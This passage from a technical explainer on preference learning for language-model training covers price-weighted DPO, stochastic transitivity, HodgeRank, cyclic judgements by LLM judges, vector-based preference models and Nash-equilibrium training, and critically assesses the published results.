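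In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact differences for CDPO and only the winners for DPO. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. The paper concludes that CDPO would still be better with a tenth of the data, but the result supports at most a sevenfold reduction, and only when the differences contain no human error.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labelers' amounts. The table shows how often each method gave the higher reward to the response the labeler preferred, first counting all held-out pairs equally and then weighting each pair by its amount.

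| β | DPO | CDPO | DPO, weighted | CDPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO never did worse than DPO, and its advantage was larger on the pairs that labelers valued most. But at β = 0.1, the setting used for the main results, both methods were barely better than chance on the unweighted measure, and at 0.25 both were much worse. On Arena-Hard, an automated test against GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The paper correctly describes this as winning almost 55% more battles, but both models lost nearly all of their battles.

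### Wealth and habits of pricing

A rich labeler may offer $10 for a correct dose and $2 for a better cover letter, while a student offers $2 and $0.40. Without an adjustment, the rich labeler would have five times as much influence. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which makes these two labelers' amounts identical. The adjustment works whenever wealth multiplies all of a person's amounts by the same number.

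Dividing the offers afterwards doesn't work if wealth also limits what a person can offer. A student with only $5 to spare might offer all $5 for a useful correction and the same for one that could save a life. The two improvements then have the same target, and division can't separate them. The proof also requires value to be linear in money, which it isn't here.

Differences in labelers' pricing habits cause a similar problem. Suppose two labelers see the same three improvements, and the first offers $1, $2 and $3 while the second offers $1, $4 and $9. After the adjustment, the first labeler's amounts are 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67, and the second's are 0.30, 1.21 and 2.73. The smallest improvement counts about as much in the first labeler's data as the middle one does in the second's.

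Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation can remove real differences. If one labeler prices only medical corrections, at $4, $8 and $12, and another prices only style changes, at $0.40, $0.80 and $1.20, the two sets of amounts become equal. Assigning pairs to labelers at random would largely prevent this.

The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and paid amounts did not differ greatly. The adjustment removes exaggeration if people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate only for improvements that sound important. Some labelers used a different unit, with a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer. A labeler who can't tell which medicine dose is right won't offer much for the safe one, however wealthy they are.

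The experiments give little evidence of how serious these problems are. In the three-prompt test, the amounts and the overall choice apparently came from the same labeler, so the test didn't require dollar amounts to be comparable across labelers. The training data did combine different people's amounts, but each pair had only one labeler. Agreement was about 67% on a small separate set of shared pairs, but this figure doesn't separate disagreements about which response is better from disagreements about how much it is worth. If all five labelers priced a few hundred of the same pairs, the researchers could check whether their amounts differ only by a constant factor.

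## Comparisons that no single score explains

All the models so far relate prices, grades and binary labels to the gap between two scores. Scores put the options in order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a "decisive disadvantage" of models built on a link function.

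### Three kinds of stochastic transitivity

Judges are noisy, so conditions on their preferences have to be about probabilities. Let p(A, B) be the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least ½.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as both p(A, B) and p(B, C).
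- Linear stochastic transitivity requires p(a, b) = F(s(a) − s(b)) for every pair, with one set of scores and one increasing link function F.

The linear condition implies the strong one, which implies the weak one. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the weak condition allows any p(A, C) of at least 50%, and the strong one any value of at least 70%. A specific link function fixes p(A, C) exactly, at 84.5% for Bradley-Terry and 85.3% for Thurstone's model. The graded models imply the same ordering for expected outcomes if all pairs share one root law or one set of cut points.

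A cycle violates all three conditions, but strong transitivity can fail without one. Suppose B is a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and C is a differently worded answer. Judges prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Strong transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least 99% of the time, but correcting B's spelling mistake would probably raise its 60% against C only slightly. The sizes of the differences may still add up. On a slider from −1 to 1, the average outcomes could be 0.02 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C and 0.12 for A over C.

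Combined preferences can form a cycle even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that one person who weighs several criteria can face the same problem.

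### Splitting outcomes into scores and cycles

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, measures how much of a set of graded comparisons a single score can explain. It takes the average outcome r(a, b) for each compared pair and finds the scores that minimize

sum over compared pairs of w(a, b) [r(a, b) − (s(a) − s(b))]²,

where w(a, b) is the number of judgements. (Their formulas subtract the scores in the opposite order.) The scores are the same as in a Gaussian GBT model with variance 1 and no prior, but HodgeRank also analyses the leftovers, the parts of the outcomes that the score gaps miss. At the minimum, each option's weighted leftovers add up to zero, so whatever an option wins by in some comparisons it loses by in others. The leftovers therefore run in loops.

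When every pair has the same number of judgements, an option's score is the sum of its outcomes divided by the number of options. The table gives these scores for two sets of three comparisons. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. In the second, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 1.

| Comparison | First set: outcome | Score gap | Leftover | Second set: outcome | Score gap | Leftover |
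|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B with C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C with A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |

In the first set, each option wins once and loses once, so every score is 0 and the scores explain nothing. In the second, the scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C. The sum of the squared outcomes always splits exactly into a part the scores explain and a leftover part. In the second set, the scores explain 8/3 of a total of 3, or 89%.

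With three options, each leftover is one third of the curl,

r(A, B) + r(B, C) + r(C, A),

which is 3 in the first set and 1 in the second. It would be 0 if A had beaten C by 2.

Binary labels hide most differences in the size of an inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues note that with outcomes of 1 and −1, the curl of three options can only be 1 or 3 in size. Three binary labels are therefore never perfectly consistent, and a cycle of "slightly better" judgements looks the same as a cycle of "much better" ones. Grades can also reveal a conflict when the winners alone give a consistent order. If A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3 and A beats C by only 1, the curl is 5.

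### Leftovers without cycles

The second set in the table needn't contain any real inconsistency. If 1 is the highest answer on the scale, a judge who finds A better than C by 2 can only answer 1.

Recording only which option won can make consistent preferences look cyclic, and this effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a judge ranks n options consistently and records every comparison as 1 or −1. The scores then explain a share 2(n + 1)/(3n) of the sum of squared outcomes, which is 89% for three options, 73% for ten, and close to two thirds for very many. The unexplained share, up to a third, can be mistaken for cycles.

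One remedy is to fit a model that allows for the cap. In the ordered logit, the top grade has no upper limit, so a single set of scores can easily fit three "much better" judgements in a consistent order. Another remedy is to transform the outcomes first. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, with A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1. The share of wins minus the share of losses is 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for A against C, which leaves a curl of 0.16. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, which leave no curl. Jiang and colleagues list both measures as possible inputs to their method.

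Random errors and differences in annotators' cut points also produce leftovers that no single score explains. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the leftover as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but a large leftover could come from a real cycle or from noise. Repeated judgements can separate the two, because averaging them reduces the noise but not the cycle.

If some pairs are missing, an inconsistent cycle can also involve more than three options. In one of the paper's examples, six options form a loop that is inconsistent as a whole, although every triangle of compared options is consistent. HodgeRank separates this kind of inconsistency from inconsistency within triangles. When most of the inconsistency is within triangles, the order of closely ranked options is doubtful, but the order of options ranked far apart can still be sound. For example, diners may disagree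 about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, while nearly all of them prefer truffles to any of the three.

A preference dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no loops, so it can't reveal a cycle.

### How often judgements cycle

Noise alone can produce cycles, so any observed rate of cycles has to be compared with the rate expected from noise. A judge who flips a fair coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model produces one 13% of the time when A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's.

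Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often two language models gave non-transitive preferences when comparing chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. They ran every comparison in both orders, twice each, and averaged the results. For four sets of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest for three chatbots of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, not far below the rate for random choices. On more than 96% of instructions, its preference in at least one pair changed with the order of the answers, so most of its cycles are probably weak evidence of which answers it prefers.

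GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so order bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

Averaged over all instructions, the win rates among 20 chatbots contained no cycles but departed slightly from Bradley-Terry. GPT-4-Turbo, this time as a contestant, was evenly matched with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. A Bradley-Terry ranking based on all pairs still correlated 96.4% with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval's usual comparison with one fixed chatbot. Single scores evidently rank chatbots well, even though judgements of individual responses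 sometimes cycle.

Both judges are models from 2023, and the better one cycled far less often, so current models may have lower rates. The evidence about people is less direct. Papers that propose models for cyclic preferences usually cite older work in psychology, such as Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), and test their models on cycles that the researchers constructed.

### Giving each response a vector

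A network trained to take both responses as input and predict the winner can represent cycles. Its prediction can depend on the order of the responses, and comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 runs of the network.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM). The network reads each response once and gives it a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single reward. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B are

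g(A, B) = x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B).

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on their order. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), as in Bradley-Terry.

If A, B and C are vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, the formula gives the sine of the angle from the first vector in a comparison to the second. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70% (log-odds of 0.87). A multiplier that depends on the prompt can make these preferences stronger. When the vectors have more entries, the formula adds up several terms of this kind, and with enough entries the model can represent any table of log-odds in which swapping the two options reverses the sign.

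Cycles can get in the way of an overall winner, however. In two dimensions, the vectors of a cycle surround the centre of the circle, and no fourth vector can beat them all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for vectors of any fixed length some cycle has this effect. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score gap:

log-odds = s(A) − s(B) + g(A, B).

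This resembles HodgeRank's split, but the two parts can overlap. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part contained some of the ranking.

### Do vectors predict better?

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of three-way cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and Bradley-Terry predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any fixed ranking gets at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so three of Bradley-Terry's four results were close to the maximum of 67%, although the paper compares them to random guessing. The test shows that the GPM can learn cycles, but because the cycles were constructed, it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

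The advantage is much less clear on ordinary benchmarks. Both teams trained on about 80,000 pairs from the same collection. The table gives each model's average accuracy at its best vector length.

| Model | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 8B | RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.9% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM | 82.3% | 91.9% | 56.4% | 70.1% |
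| Hybrid | – | – | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Choosing the best length after seeing the results favours the GPM and the hybrid. Removing single parts of the hybrid lowered its average by up to 1.1 points, about its lead over the GPM, but raised it by up to 0.6 in some settings. On RewardBench 2's tie questions, the Llama scores of 74.5% and 73.5% differ by only one question (76 and 75 out of 102), although Huang and colleagues call the hybrid's superiority there consistent.

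These benchmarks also can't show whether cycles matter. RewardBench has one better and one worse response per prompt, and in most of RewardBench 2 the model must pick the best of four. A model that gives each response a single score could get all of these right. Any gain must come from how easily the models learn, perhaps because the GPM rescales its vectors to length 1. A proper test would need several responses per prompt and repeated human judgements of every pair, some of them held out.

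### Training towards an equilibrium

When preferences are cyclic, there is no highest reward to train a policy toward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead treats training as a game between two policies. Each gives a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing, so no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that adding the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy makes the equilibrium unique.

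Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks A first because A wins most often. A policy trained on those scores with a weak penalty will nearly always give A, although most judges prefer C to A. The equilibrium without a penalty gives A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, and every response wins half its comparisons against this mixture. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the argument that such equilibria give more diverse responses than reward-based training.

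Developers approach the equilibrium in rounds. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), each round samples several responses from the current policy, estimates each one's win rate against the others, and sets

new π(y) proportional to π(y) exp(η × win rate of y),

where η controls the size of the step. IPO, by contrast, keeps the opponent fixed. Zhang and colleagues' variant, general preference optimization (GPO), uses average log-odds instead of win rates. In the example, this would raise C's share at the equilibrium from 67% to 73%, so the result depends on the scale of the payoffs. The convergence proofs concern the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas the experiments test the policy from a single round.

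Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each method. The final AlpacaEval results were:

| Preference model and method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Average length, Bradley-Terry / GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
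| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The GPM raised the ordinary win rate in all four settings, but its policies wrote longer responses, and Bradley-Terry was ahead in every setting once the win rates were corrected for length.

Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid. With a schedule that changes the payoffs between rounds, it won 46.8% on Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the GPM. But the schedule multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t in round t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round doubles the score part and gives the cyclic part no weight, and in the third round the cyclic part has 42% of its normal weight. The gain from the schedule may therefore come from the larger score part.

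### What is lost without a scalar reward

With a scalar reward, the order of two responses doesn't depend on which others are available, but with cyclic preferences it can. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. Adding a near-copy of B raises A's average to 57% and lowers C's to 43%, because A now has two rivals that it usually beats and C has two that it usually loses to. A developer who picks the response with the highest average would choose A only because B appeared twice.

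Training also no longer has a fixed target. The exact solution behind DPO requires a reward that stays the same as the policy changes, but in a game the value of a response depends on the opponent, so each round requires new samples and comparisons. Progress is harder to measure because a policy can beat its predecessor in every round and still end up back where it started. The GPM's loss is also no longer convex in the numbers the model fits, so the proof that a better outcome can't lower an option's score no longer applies.

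Strength of preference can also be lost, because win rates and log-odds measure agreement about which option is better. An obvious spelling correction can therefore earn a higher payoff than a safer medicine dose. Graded outcomes could serve as payoffs instead, because r(a, b) already changes sign when the options are swapped. Zhang and colleagues give a squared loss that fits the GPM to continuous comparison scores, although they define those scores as log-odds. Replacing the log-odds with grades would let the model represent both cycles and strength of preference, but the developer would again have to choose a numerical value for each grade.
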